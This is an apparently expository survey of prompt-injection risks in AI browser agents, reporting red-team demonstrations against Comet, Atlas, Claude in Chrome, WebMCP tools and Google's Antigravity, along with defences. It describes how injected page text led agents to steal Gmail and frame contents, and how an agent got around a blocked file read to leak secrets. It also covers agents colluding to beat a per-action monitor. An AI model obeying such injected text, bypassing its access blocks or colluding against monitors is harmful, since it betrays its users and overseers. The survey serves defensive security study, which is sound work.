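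Signing in again also brings back some of the risk. In February 2025, the developer Simon Willison (2025) described a demonstration against Operator by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Operator's browser was separate from the user's but still logged in to a Hacker News account. Injected text made Operator open that account, read the user's private email address and pass it to the attacker. Willison was uneasy that Operator kept cookies between sessions by default, since users could easily forget to erase them. OpenAI's current cloud browser also keeps logins for later tasks.

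A separate browser is therefore safest when it has few logins and keeps them only briefly. OpenAI's guidance partly follows this principle. It recommends the desktop app's built-in browser, which has its own cookies, for public pages, and the Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing logins. For the laptop errand, the agent could visit both shops in a browser with no logins and sign in only to write the comparison. A hostile review might then lead the agent to damage the document, but the agent would have no access to the user's bank account.

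Even one login can give the agent access to more than the task needs. If the document is in Google Docs, the same Google login usually opens the user's Gmail and calendar too. The user could avoid that by creating a second Google account for the agent and sharing only that document with it.

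## Why returned page content is the main way in for untrusted input

Zhang and colleagues call the return of a tool's output "the crucial stage at which untrusted content can begin to enter" an agent's work. They reason from the order of events in the agent loop. On the first pass of the laptop errand, the model has only the developer's instructions and the user's request, both from people the system has to trust anyway. The shop's page, which comes back after the first tool call, is the first text that a stranger could have written.

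In the notation of the loop, where s is the developer's instructions and u is the user's request:

```
a(1) = M(s, u)                 no stranger's text yet
o(1) = E(a(1))                 the first shop's page
a(2) = M(s, u, a(1), o(1))     the page can influence this choice
```

A reviewer's text can also influence later steps, because the second action may depend on it and the service adds that action to the history for every later step. From then on, a stranger could have affected any part of the context except s and u. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their defence. When a tool returns a raw page with an AI-written summary, their system discards the summary and checks the raw page, because a hostile page can distort its summary.

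They also flag every tool whose output could contain outside content, such as web pages, emails, calendar entries or uploaded files. Each use of a flagged tool triggers a check. They generally don't flag tools that only compute something, but a browser agent has few of those, since even a click can return a new snapshot of the page.

Untrusted text can also reach the model before it has called any tool, because some products attach part of the open page to the user's request. But this happens once per request, while a long task can return hundreds of observations.

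### Instructions and data in one sequence

Most software handles text from strangers without much trouble. A shop's database, for example, stores customers' reviews without running any of them as commands. Programs used to paste users' text straight into database commands, so attackers could type in commands of their own. Programmers fixed this problem, known as SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text apart from the command so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

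*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token from the text so far. The agency concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

Developers try to help models distinguish page text from the user's request by putting markers around page text and training models to give it less authority. Parker (2025) describes both techniques on behalf of Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, but still calls the model that plans Chrome's actions "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages.

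An attacker can imitate markers. When Trail of Bits tested Comet in April 2025, the agent often acted on page text formatted to look like a system instruction or a message from the user.

The position of page text in the context may also matter. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* cites earlier research in which models paid more attention to the beginning and end of a prompt than to the middle. It infers that Browser Use's layout made injected instructions more likely to work because page text came at the end, but it reports no comparison with other layouts.

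Researchers described attacks through retrieved text before today's browser agents existed. Early work on prompt injection assumed the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker could instead place text where an application would later retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

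Greshake and colleagues examined several systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read the current page. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. The page text reached the model in much the same way as an observation does in a browser agent. But a sidebar chatbot could do little except write to the user, so many of the attacks they described involved deception, such as a false summary or a request for personal details. They warned that the risk would grow as models gained more autonomy.

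They also noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the details. Someone attacking a browser agent, for example, doesn't need to know how a user's inbox is arranged, because the agent can find its way around it.

The comparison with code is limited because a computer runs every valid instruction it receives, while a model may ignore an injected instruction or warn the user about it. If an agent reads a page with a hostile review, the review will normally enter the context, but whether the model obeys it depends on the model and the attacker's wording.

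### Who can write the page

Zverev et al. and Parker name the same three sources of hostile content: a website the attacker runs, content the attacker posts on a legitimate website, and a third-party frame. Zhang et al. list only the first two.

An attacker who runs a website, or has completely taken over an honest one, controls its text, layout, hidden elements and forms, and can redirect visitors to other addresses. The hard part is getting an agent to visit. Greshake and colleagues suggested that attackers could push their pages up the search rankings, and an agent looking for laptop prices might well choose its shops from search results.

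An attacker who posts on an honest site controls much less, usually a few lines of text or an image. Zverev and colleagues note that a site that let users post richer content, such as HTML, would already have a conventional security hole. The attacker benefits because the post appears on a site that the user trusts and may be logged in to.

Chaikin and Sahib reported an attack of this kind on Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, describes how instructions in a Reddit post could make Comet, when asked to summarise the thread, find the user's email address, start an account recovery and fetch the resulting code from a logged-in Gmail session. Perplexity tried to fix the problem, but Brave later reported that the fixes had been defeated.

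Attackers can also send text to a particular person. Trail of Bits sent a direct message to an Instagram account and waited for its owner to ask an agent for a summary of the page or of the latest message. The agent then followed instructions in the message, collected contact names or parts of other conversations, and sent them out. The user hadn't visited a suspicious site or clicked on anything unusual.

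A third-party frame, often an advertisement, can put an attacker's text inside someone else's page. The same-origin policy prevents scripts in the frame and the page from reading each other's content, but if the agent reads both, their text ends up in the same context. According to Parker, Chrome's automated attack tests prioritize advertisements and social media posts because these can reach many users.

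A single page can contain content from several of these sources. On the laptop shop's page, the browser can identify an advertisement in a frame by its separate origin. But the price and a customer's review both come from the shop's server, and only the shop knows which text its staff wrote. If an attacker has taken over the shop's site, the price is untrustworthy too, even though its origin is unchanged.

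The user's private data may also be on that origin, for example in an order history. Zverev and colleagues point out that an agent could leak this data by posting it in a public comment on the same site. The data would stay within one origin, so the same-origin policy wouldn't apply.

### Four data paths

Hostile text in the context doesn't do much harm by itself. Trail of Bits analysed what else an attacker needs by dividing the system into four zones: the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites that hold the user's private data, and the rest of the internet. Each tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits identified four kinds of unwanted movement:

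| Data path | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection (INJECTION) | From the internet into the context | The agent reads a page with hostile text |
| Context in (CTX_IN) | From the user's websites into the context | The agent opens the user's inbox |
| Reverse context in (REV_CTX_IN) | From the context into the user's websites or browser data | The agent logs the user in to an account |
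| Context out (CTX_OUT) | From the context to the internet | The agent opens an address that contains private data |

With injection alone, an attacker can change what the agent tells the user. In one demonstration, Trail of Bits made an agent claim that the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Adding context out lets the attacker steal what is already in the conversation. If the agent can also bring in data from the user's accounts, the attacker can steal that too:

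```
injection                               →  false answers
injection + context out                 →  leak of the conversation
injection + context in + context out    →  leak of private account data
```

The path that carries data out of the agent's context is hard to close off, because any tool that can request a web address can put data into that address. Trail of Bits got data out through requests to domains on an approved list, and also through ordinary web searches. One tool can also cover two of the paths. In another attack, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, and the personalised results revealed which city the user was in.

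Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two well-known web attacks, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. A hijacked agent can do roughly what both of them do. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script, which the browser runs with that site's privileges. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request, along with the user's cookies, to another site where the user is logged in.

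Because of this similarity, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. But the similarity is weaker when it comes to fixing the problem at its source. Websites can prevent much cross-site scripting by escaping users' text, which means encoding special characters so that the browser displays them instead of treating them as markup. An English sentence can't be escaped so that a model can read it without being influenced by it.

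The place where hostile text enters may not be the best place to stop an attack. A leak of account data requires injection, context in and context out, so blocking any one of them prevents it. An isolated browser without the user's logins, for example, blocks context in. A false answer requires only injection, so there is no later data transfer to block.

### The Comet audit, step by step

Trail of Bits' audit of Comet, in which a request to summarise an attacker's page ended with the theft of the user's Gmail messages, shows how the paths combine over several passes of the loop. The simplest version went like this:

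| Step | What the agent did | What it received | Data path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the page | Instructions to fetch three more pages and combine them | Injection |
| 2 | Opened the first of the three | The user's Gmail, because the address redirected there | Context in |
| 3 | Opened the other two | More content from the attacker's site | Injection |
| 4 | Opened a final address that included everything it had collected | A response from the attacker's server, which now had the emails | Context out |

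The labels come from Trail of Bits' later work, but they fit the audit well.

The agent asked for a page on the attacker's site, apparently to finish the summary, but a redirect made the browser return the user's email instead. Checking the requested address would have shown only a continuation of the page the user wanted to read. Scanning the Gmail page for injected instructions might also have turned up nothing, because the attacker hadn't written any of it.

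Each tool call also looks fairly harmless on its own. Agents often open several pages to answer one question, and many users want their agent to read email. The harm came from the order of the calls and the private text inside the last address.

In another version, the attacker's page presented the whole procedure as a security check that the agent had to complete before continuing. A third attack used two pages. The first contained a fake user message that sent the agent to the second page and authorised it to share personal information there. The second page then used that permission. The attack worked because the first observation stayed in the agent's history and affected how the model treated the second.

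One Trail of Bits attack succeeded using a fake system warning that contained several accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. It is therefore hard to conclude much from a failed attack, since a trivial change to the text might have made it succeed.

The audit showed that these attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they worked. It also examined a pre-launch version of Comet.

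### What seven browsers let their agents read

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington assumed that some prompt injections would succeed and examined what an attacker could then reach. In late January and early February 2026, they tested seven browsers with AI assistants. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

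The researchers built test pages about a person named Alice and put a different animal in each part. For example, the main page said that Alice liked cats, an embedded frame said that she liked horses, and a hidden element mentioned donkeys. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

Other pages had a text box and a password box. The researchers typed a word into each and asked the agent what they had entered. They also tested whether the agent would type into the boxes itself, first at the user's request and then because of instructions on the page. In the second case, they told the agent to take any actions the page specified.

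| Browser or agent | Read a frame from another origin | Read a hidden element | Read a typed password | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | No | No | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
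| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Yes | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |

The agents that could do the most for the user were also the most useful to an attacker. All four that read frames from other origins could also type into pages, which gives an attacker both a source of data and a way to send it out. Brave, Edge and Firefox neither read those frames nor typed into pages in these tests, but they also couldn't have filled in the laptop comparison.

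Passwords are a separate worry, because Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could report the actual characters of a typed password even though the browser displays them as dots. The agents must therefore have had access to more than an image of the page.

Atlas in Agent Mode didn't report text scrolled out of view inside a frame, and neither did Claude in Chrome when the frame came from another origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner infer that the agents read these frames from screenshots. A screenshot contains everything visible in the window, regardless of origin, so the browser's separation of code from different origins doesn't affect it.

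Gemini read the researchers' frame, which is somewhat surprising because Parker had written about two months earlier, in December 2025, that Chrome's design hides frames from the model if their origins aren't relevant to the task. Parker also said that Google had started with a simpler version of the design, which may explain the result. Or Chrome may have counted the frame as relevant, since the question was about the page that contained it.

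These results have some limits. The researchers marked an ability as present if they observed it once, and tried at least three more times if an agent failed or refused. They often couldn't tell whether an agent lacked an ability or had refused to use it. The difference matters for security because an attacker may be able to get a model past a refusal but can't make it reveal text it never received.

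### The theft on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full cross-origin theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page contained a frame from another domain and a simplified prompt injection. Atlas summarised the page, including the frame, and typed the summary into a form on the outer page. The form submitted automatically, which sent the owner of the outer page the frame's contents, which a script on that page couldn't have read.

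The attack also worked in the other direction, with the frame stealing from the page around it. This version is probably more serious. A hostile page can steal from a bank's page in a frame only if the bank allows other sites to frame it and the browser sends the user's cookies with the framed request, which modern sites and browsers often prevent. A hostile advertisement on a webmail page doesn't face those obstacles, because the user has already opened the private page.

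Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Comet had the abilities the attack requires, but they refused the researchers' basic injection. Claude in Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in a page, even inside a frame from another origin. In a demonstration, instructions in a frame led it to alter the page around the frame, though only after the user confirmed. In an FAQ about the study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude in Chrome because of its ability to run JavaScript.

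OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had also declined the report by the time the University of Washington publicised the study. OpenAI's objection has some merit. The study shows what happens once an injection works, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try to develop sophisticated injections. If injections almost never worked, the ability to read frames would matter much less.

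Later evidence suggests that browser agents did fall for injections fairly often. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents handle private information on one page, then do an ordinary task on a page from another origin that contained an injection asking for that information. The pages were mostly synthetic, and a run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet also leaked data with each of the three models the researchers selected in it.

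Atlas leaked the data more often when the second page was an online form (29 of 30 runs) than when it resembled X, Discord, GitHub or Reddit (70 of 120). This may be partly because an attacker can own a whole form but controls only a post or comment on the other sites. Forms also usually ask for information, so a request for personal details looks less out of place there.

Wang and colleagues found that private data could leak even without an attacker. They put a private page in a frame inside a page from another origin, then asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. Private data from the frame ended up in the outer page in every run. The researchers observed no leaks when the agent visited the two pages separately, with no injected text.

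## Other ways untrusted input reaches the model

Zhang and colleagues check a tool's output for attacks when the tool returns it. This keeps the security rules in one place instead of spreading them through every tool's code, but it misses outside text that reaches the model without a tool call.

Researchers have described several other ways for untrusted input to reach the model. Some carry ordinary web content in the user's first message, a web address, a saved chat or the description of a tool. Others depend on taking over software that the agent's designers trusted, such as the browser. Zverev and colleagues make a similar distinction when they set the scope of SPIDES, leaving attacks on browsers and websites to conventional security. A designer can extend a text check to web content wherever it arrives, but that check won't repair a browser an attacker has taken over.

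### Text sent with the user's request

Firefox is unusual in displaying this kind of prompt, which appears in the chat window. When the user clicks "Summarize page", Firefox generates a message that gives the tab's title and the "selection", then asks for a concise summary with headers and bulleted lists. In the test by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the selection was the text of the whole outer page, although nobody had highlighted anything. Firefox left out the embedded frame and did not indicate that it existed.

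The title and the selected text both come from the page, but the model receives them inside the user's message. Only tags, which an attacker can imitate, mark where each begins and ends. Even the title may have been written by a stranger, since a forum usually takes it from the first post in a thread. All of this text passes through the user client without a tool call, so a check on tool outputs would never run on it.

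In Firefox, the model can't click or type, so an attacker gains little from this and the likely harm is a misleading summary. Users can also inspect the prompt, though few will reread a whole page in a chat panel to look for one hostile sentence.

Agents that can act receive similar text. Browser Use's prompt includes information about the tabs and the current web address, according to *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner used Atlas without Agent Mode, they got a response stating that each message included the content of the active tab, but they caution that models' accounts of their own workings aren't always reliable.

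Web addresses can carry untrusted text too, because whoever runs a site can put almost any words after the domain name. If the address is in a link on a page, the agent receives it with the rest of the page, so a check on tool outputs can catch it. Zhang and colleagues include such links among their 11 attack types. The 20-odd detectors they tested averaged 84.1% balanced accuracy on these links, the second-highest average of any attack type. Balanced accuracy weights hostile and clean pages equally.

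The text of an address that the user clicks or pastes can reach the agent before any tool has returned a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite two news reports from October 2025, one that fake addresses tricked Atlas into executing hidden commands and another that a single click could make Comet steal its user's data. A website can also change the "current address" line in Browser Use's prompt by redirecting the visitor.

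### Saved chats and memory

Every product in the Washington tests except Claude in Chrome saved the user's conversations. Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Comet also used past conversations to answer questions in another tab. Near the end of the experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals their fictional persona Alice liked. It listed seven, including sheep, pigs and koalas, and attributed them to past conversations and pages the user had visited.

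The researchers infer that an attacker could poison this memory. If one of the pages had come from a hostile site and falsely stated that Alice liked monkeys, Comet might have added monkeys to the list. The researchers showed that the conditions for this attack exist, but they didn't carry it out or measure how often it would work.

They also describe a more serious case, in which the user visits a phishing site that imitates a bank and lists a false phone number. The agent may recognise the fake while reading the page, but when the user later asks for the bank's number, it may retrieve the false one without remembering that the page was suspicious. Atlas showed some confusion of this sort when the researchers asked it to combine the contents of tabs they had named, sometimes using information from other pages. But the agents' recall was erratic, so an attacker couldn't count on the agent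 recalling a planted fact.

A check on tool outputs can stop this only when the agent first reads the page, because after that the text comes from the agent service's own storage. The check would probably miss the phone number, since a false number is data injection and contains no instruction to detect. Trail of Bits similarly notes that false information in the chat history can influence later decisions without the user noticing. Interest in such attacks is growing. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate teams published over about ten days in July.

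Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend keeping a reliable record of the source of everything the agent takes in. The agent could then at least tell the user that the bank's phone number came from a site with a different address.

### Tools that websites offer to agents

WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a website offer functions directly to an agent. The laptop shop could register a tool that returns a model's specifications, and the agent would call it instead of searching the page. The site's scripts supply each tool's name, description and parameters. Websites can sign up to use WebMCP early through a Chrome origin trial. According to Google's documentation, the standard may still change (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

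The model needs a tool's description before it can choose to call the tool. In the simple agent loop, the tool list is part of the developer's instructions, s. If an agent adds WebMCP tools to that list, the website that provides them writes part of s, which the model is meant to follow above any other text.

Chrome for Developers (2026) warns agent makers about hostile tool definitions and hostile text in a tool's results, such as a user comment that an honest site returns. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) made 80 attempts at each type of attack. They simulated a malicious third-party script, such as advertising code, on an otherwise honest site. The browser treats this script as part of the site's origin, so it can register tools there. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and private data reached the attacker.

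| Defence | Successes with hostile text in a description | Successes with hostile text in a result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels from the browser | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| A fixed rule that strips out the text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| A quarantined model that reads the text first | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Without a defence, attacks in tool descriptions worked 86% of the time and attacks in tool results 53%. These figures are the best evidence against checking only what tools return. They come from one language model and an emulated version of WebMCP, so the exact rates may not carry over to real products. Fewer people can attack through tool descriptions, because a customer who can post a review can't register a tool, though someone who runs a hostile website can register any number of them.

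The browser's labels didn't help because any script that registers a tool receives valid credentials for it, so the advertising code looked as trustworthy as the shop's own code. Removing the tool's description left its name in place. The attack then never succeeded when the name was unrelated to the task, but it succeeded 70% of the time when the name sounded like an essential step.

The quarantined model did better because it read the description and judged it. Lee and colleagues then gave an attacker the model's instructions, along with feedback on each attempt. The attacker got past the check in 15 of 16 cases, usually after one rewrite, by moving the persuasive text into the tool's name. The researchers propose holding back every tool call until the system has checked all the text the agent can see about the tools, including their names.

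Chang, Yu and Yeh (2026) describe how third-party scripts can introduce malicious tools mid-session, so the system has to check the list of tools when the page loads and again whenever the list changes.

Removing a bad tool doesn't remove the text it has already returned. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, a tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Deleting the tool at that point reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instructions were still in the agent's history. The rate fell to zero when the full system also stopped treating the old text as trusted.

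Chrome for Developers advises agent makers to scan tool descriptions and page context before any tool runs, and then to scan the results. It separately advises websites to mark tools that return outsiders' text, and to limit descriptions to 500 characters and names to 30 (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Honest sites may well comply, but an attacker has no reason to mark a tool, and can still make its name sound like an essential step within 30 characters.

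### Other browser extensions

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the security firm Forever Security disclosed BragJack, a demonstration in which one malicious extension hijacked AI features in five products. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), each product accepted commands from a trusted page on its maker's website, and the extension took over that page. It could control the agents in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Chrome's Gemini feature, it could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but it couldn't control an agent.

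Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this from ordinary prompt injection because the extension supplies the agent's complete instructions. In the loop's notation, the attacker replaces the user's request, u. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages wouldn't help, since the request would appear to come from the user. The extension could also send some commands straight to the browser, which would leave no text in the context for a detector to examine.

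BragJack works only if the user has installed the attacker's extension, and The Hacker News reports no attacks outside the demonstrations. An extension with permission to alter web pages can usually read the user's email anyway, so some of the harm isn't new, but access to local files and the camera goes well beyond what such an extension should have. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings about Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account, although it says it received bounties for all five products.

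CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported in May 2026 that any other extension could hijack Claude's. In July, according to Constantin, Manifold Security showed that another extension could fake a user's click and start one of Claude's built-in tasks, which could read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The task ran silently in the mode that lets Claude act without asking.

### Forged messages from a hijacked page

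Browsers display each site in a separate process, so an attacker who takes over one page can't easily reach the others. Lee, Keum and colleagues studied what such an attacker could do when the browser also contained an agent (*Site Isolation is Dead*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). The hijacked process could send the agent a message forged to look as if it came from the panel where the user types.

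The researchers tested two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, and eight of the nine accepted forged requests. The exception was WebPilot, which only reads and summarises certain pages, so an attacker had nothing useful to request. All nine exposed some stored data, such as chat histories, email addresses or the keys that give access to a paid model.

This attack requires a serious bug in the browser. The researchers used an old version of Chromium with known flaws, but they estimate that a suitable bug in Chrome became known at least every two months between 2023 and 2025. Agentic browsers that are slow to install security patches stay vulnerable longer. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would normally need a second bug to reach the user's other sites, but the agent makes this unnecessary because it has permission to work across them.

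Forged requests also accomplished more than text injected into a page. In the same study, injected text made BrowserOS take a single unwanted step in 89% of attempts and Nanobrowser in 52%, but it failed whenever the attack required several steps. A forged request got BrowserOS to open a conference submission site, read the user's paper and send its abstract to the attacker.

Their main remedy is for the agent to verify where each request came from. The browser's central process records the true origin of every message, and a hijacked page can't alter that record. This would stop the forged messages, but it wouldn't have stopped BragJack, because its commands came from the page the product was supposed to trust.

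BrowserOS later changed its design so that a small server on the user's computer received the requests. The researchers found that a malicious page could send forged requests to this server without exploiting any browser bug. The agent's software didn't check who sent a message, so a website could send the model messages that appeared to come from the user.

### Flagging every source

Zhang and colleagues have a good reply for the routes that carry web content, which is to flag every source that can contain outside text, whichever part of the system delivers it. These sources would include page details from the client, web addresses, tool definitions and saved memories. The agent service is a natural place for the check because it assembles the context. Chrome already advises scanning tool descriptions as well as results, which is part of this approach.

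Attacks on real websites also support the view that returned pages are the main way in for untrusted input. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the successor benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, includes 32,187 pairs of pages based on injections that appeared on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The evidence for the other routes comes mostly from researchers' demonstrations. But *BrowseSafe++* started from web pages that a deployed agent had read, so it couldn't have found a poisoned memory, and it doesn't show how much attackers use the other routes.

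Wider flagging would probably cause more false alarms. A tool description is supposed to tell the model how to use the tool, so a detector can't treat every instruction in it as an attack. The service can also flag only those memories whose source it recorded. A forged user request wouldn't be flagged at all, because the system treats the user's words as trusted.

| Route | Type | Where it passes through | Would a check on tool outputs catch it? | More suitable check |
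|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page title or text in the user's message | Web content | User client | No | Scan page text from the client |
| Text in a web address | Web content | Returned page, user client or prompt details | Only in a returned page | Scan addresses wherever they enter |
| Saved chats and memory | Web content | Agent service | Perhaps when the agent first reads the page, but probably not false facts | Keep the source with each memory |
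| WebMCP tool definition | Web content | Browsing environment, then the list of tools | No | Scan names and descriptions before any call, and after each change |
| WebMCP tool result | Web content | Browsing environment | Yes, if the check recognises the attack | Scan the result |
| Another extension | Hijacked software | The vendor's trusted page or the agent's extension | No | Protect trusted pages from other extensions and verify user clicks |
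| Forged message from a hijacked page | Hijacked software | The browser's internal messages | No | Verify the sender and patch the browser |

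## What changes when an agent delegates to subagents

A subagent's report is hard to classify as trusted or untrusted because a trusted model writes it, but often from pages that strangers wrote. The parent agent, which started the subagent, has to use the report without having read those pages.

### How delegation works

Zhang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the developer gives the main agent a tool that starts a subagent. The subagent runs its own loop in its own environment, perhaps for dozens of steps, and its final answer returns to the main agent as a single observation.

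Suppose the user on the laptop errand also asks the agent to read the customer reviews and order the better-reviewed model. The agent could start one subagent for each laptop. In the notation of the agent loop:

```
a(t) = delegate(u')            the parent starts a subagent with request u'
b(k) = M'(s', u', g(k−1))      the subagent chooses each of its own steps
o(t) = r                       its report r is the parent's observation
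```

Here s' stands for the subagent's standing instructions and g for its history, which fills up with review pages. Only the report r enters the parent's history. The request u' serves the subagent as the user's request u serves the parent, but the parent's model writes u', so anything the parent has already read can affect it.

Developers use subagents partly to save space in the parent agent's context. If each page takes 5,000 tokens, reading 20 pages of reviews would add 100,000 tokens to the parent's context, while a subagent's short report on them might add 300. Subagents can also work at the same time. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, gives the main agent and every subagent a separate context of 128,000 tokens and allows up to 128 subagents to run at once.

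Comet's command for delegating is CreateSubagent, which Zenity Labs found among the messages to Comet's browser extension. Agent-E, an open-source framework that Cheong and colleagues included in their privacy tests, always divides the work between a planner and a navigator. The planner breaks the user's task into steps, and the navigator carries out each step in the browser and reports back. The planner can then revise the remaining steps.

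### The same check at every level

Zhang and colleagues write that their account of the agent loop applies to such hierarchies "without loss of generality." There is a good argument for this. A subagent gets web content through its own tools, so the service can check each page before the subagent's model reads it. If that check catches every injected instruction, none can reach the subagent's report, and the parent is safe too. The same reasoning works for any number of levels. The report is also a tool output, so the service can check it as well. Developers would only need to apply the existing defence in every loop.

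However, no detector catches everything, and checking the report is less effective than checking the page. A parent that delegates its reading receives only a summary, the kind of text that Zhang and colleagues discard in favour of the raw page. The subagent may already have turned a crude command into a polite recommendation, which a detector would have more trouble recognising. A false battery life would look normal to the detector in both the page and the report.

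*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that checking each agent protects the whole system. In a coding test, a monitor that judged one action at a time cut a single compromised agent's attack success rate from 72% to 12%. But when two agents worked together, their attack succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor. Each agent's actions could look harmless on their own. The two agents were colluding deliberately, though, which an honest parent and subagent wouldn't do.

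### The Antigravity case

The argument for checking returned pages is mainly about text that a subagent sends to its parent, but an attack can also use the request that the parent sends to the subagent. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (November 2025) describes an example in Antigravity, Google's code editor. The editor's main agent runs on Gemini and can start a browser subagent, for instance to open the application that the main agent is building.

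In the demonstration, a programmer wants to add an Oracle feature to an application and gives the agent a link to an online guide. An attacker has hidden instructions in one-point type halfway down the guide. After reading them, the main agent sets out to send material to a tool that would supposedly help the programmer understand the code. It collects code and looks for passwords and keys in a file called .env. Antigravity's default settings stop its file reader from opening that file, so the agent prints the contents with a terminal command.

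The agent then puts the stolen data into a web address and starts a browser subagent to open it. Antigravity lets the subagent visit only approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and view the requests it receives. Once the subagent opens the address, the attacker can read the data.

The browser subagent carried out an instruction from the main agent and did not itself follow an injection. Scanning the page it opened would not have prevented the leak, because the data had already left with the request for that page. A check on the original guide might have stopped the attack, so the case is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' approach. But once the main agent had read the guide, no later check on incoming pages could have helped.

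Removing the subagent wouldn't have made Antigravity safe either. PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out that didn't need the browser tools. It also doubted that users would notice an attack, since Antigravity encourages them to run several agents in the background and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review. PromptArmor didn't report the problem to Google before publishing, reasoning that Google already warned users about data theft when they first opened the program. Google may have changed the defaults since.

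### Readers that can't act

Delegation can also be a defence if the model that reads untrusted text cannot act on it. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model, like the one in SPIDES, reads the untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

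If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model issues steps equivalent to these:

```
email   = fetch_latest_email()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", email)
show_user("Your latest email, summarised:", summary)
```

The privileged model works only with the names "email" and "summary". The controller keeps the actual text and inserts it where needed. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the instruction may distort the quarantined model's summary, but that model can't delete anything. The privileged model could delete the inbox, but it never receives the instruction.

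Willison's design takes away the quarantined model's tools and also requires that its text never go back to the privileged model, because an injection can make a model repeat it in its output. He allowed an exception for answers from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can verify. Most subagents don't meet these conditions. They can usually click and type, and even one with no tools would break the second condition if its parent read a free-text report from it.

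Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. It also doesn't stop a hostile email from producing a summary that persuades the user to copy private text into an attacker's website.

The pattern had another flaw, which CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, was designed to fix. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The quarantined model has to find Bob's address and the document's name in the meeting notes. Hostile text in those notes can supply the wrong address, even though it can't add a step to the plan. As Willison explains, CaMeL converts the request into a program in a Python-like language, then checks the inputs and outputs of each step to make sure data goes only where it should. A rule could block the email unless the address comes from the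 user's contacts.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They distinguish control flow (which steps run and under what conditions) from data flow (the values those steps use). Their planner fixes the control flow by writing the whole plan before any model processes the screen's contents, so the plan has to include a branch for each likely situation. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks that used conventional software tools.

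Data flow is harder to protect on a screen. A rule about sending email is easy to write, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data rules for this reason. They showed that an attacker could then use Branch Steering, which changes which part of the plan runs without changing the plan itself. For example, many plans include a branch for closing cookie notices, so the attacker draws a fake notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model identifies it as a cookie notice, the plan takes the branch for closing it, and the click opens the attacker's site.

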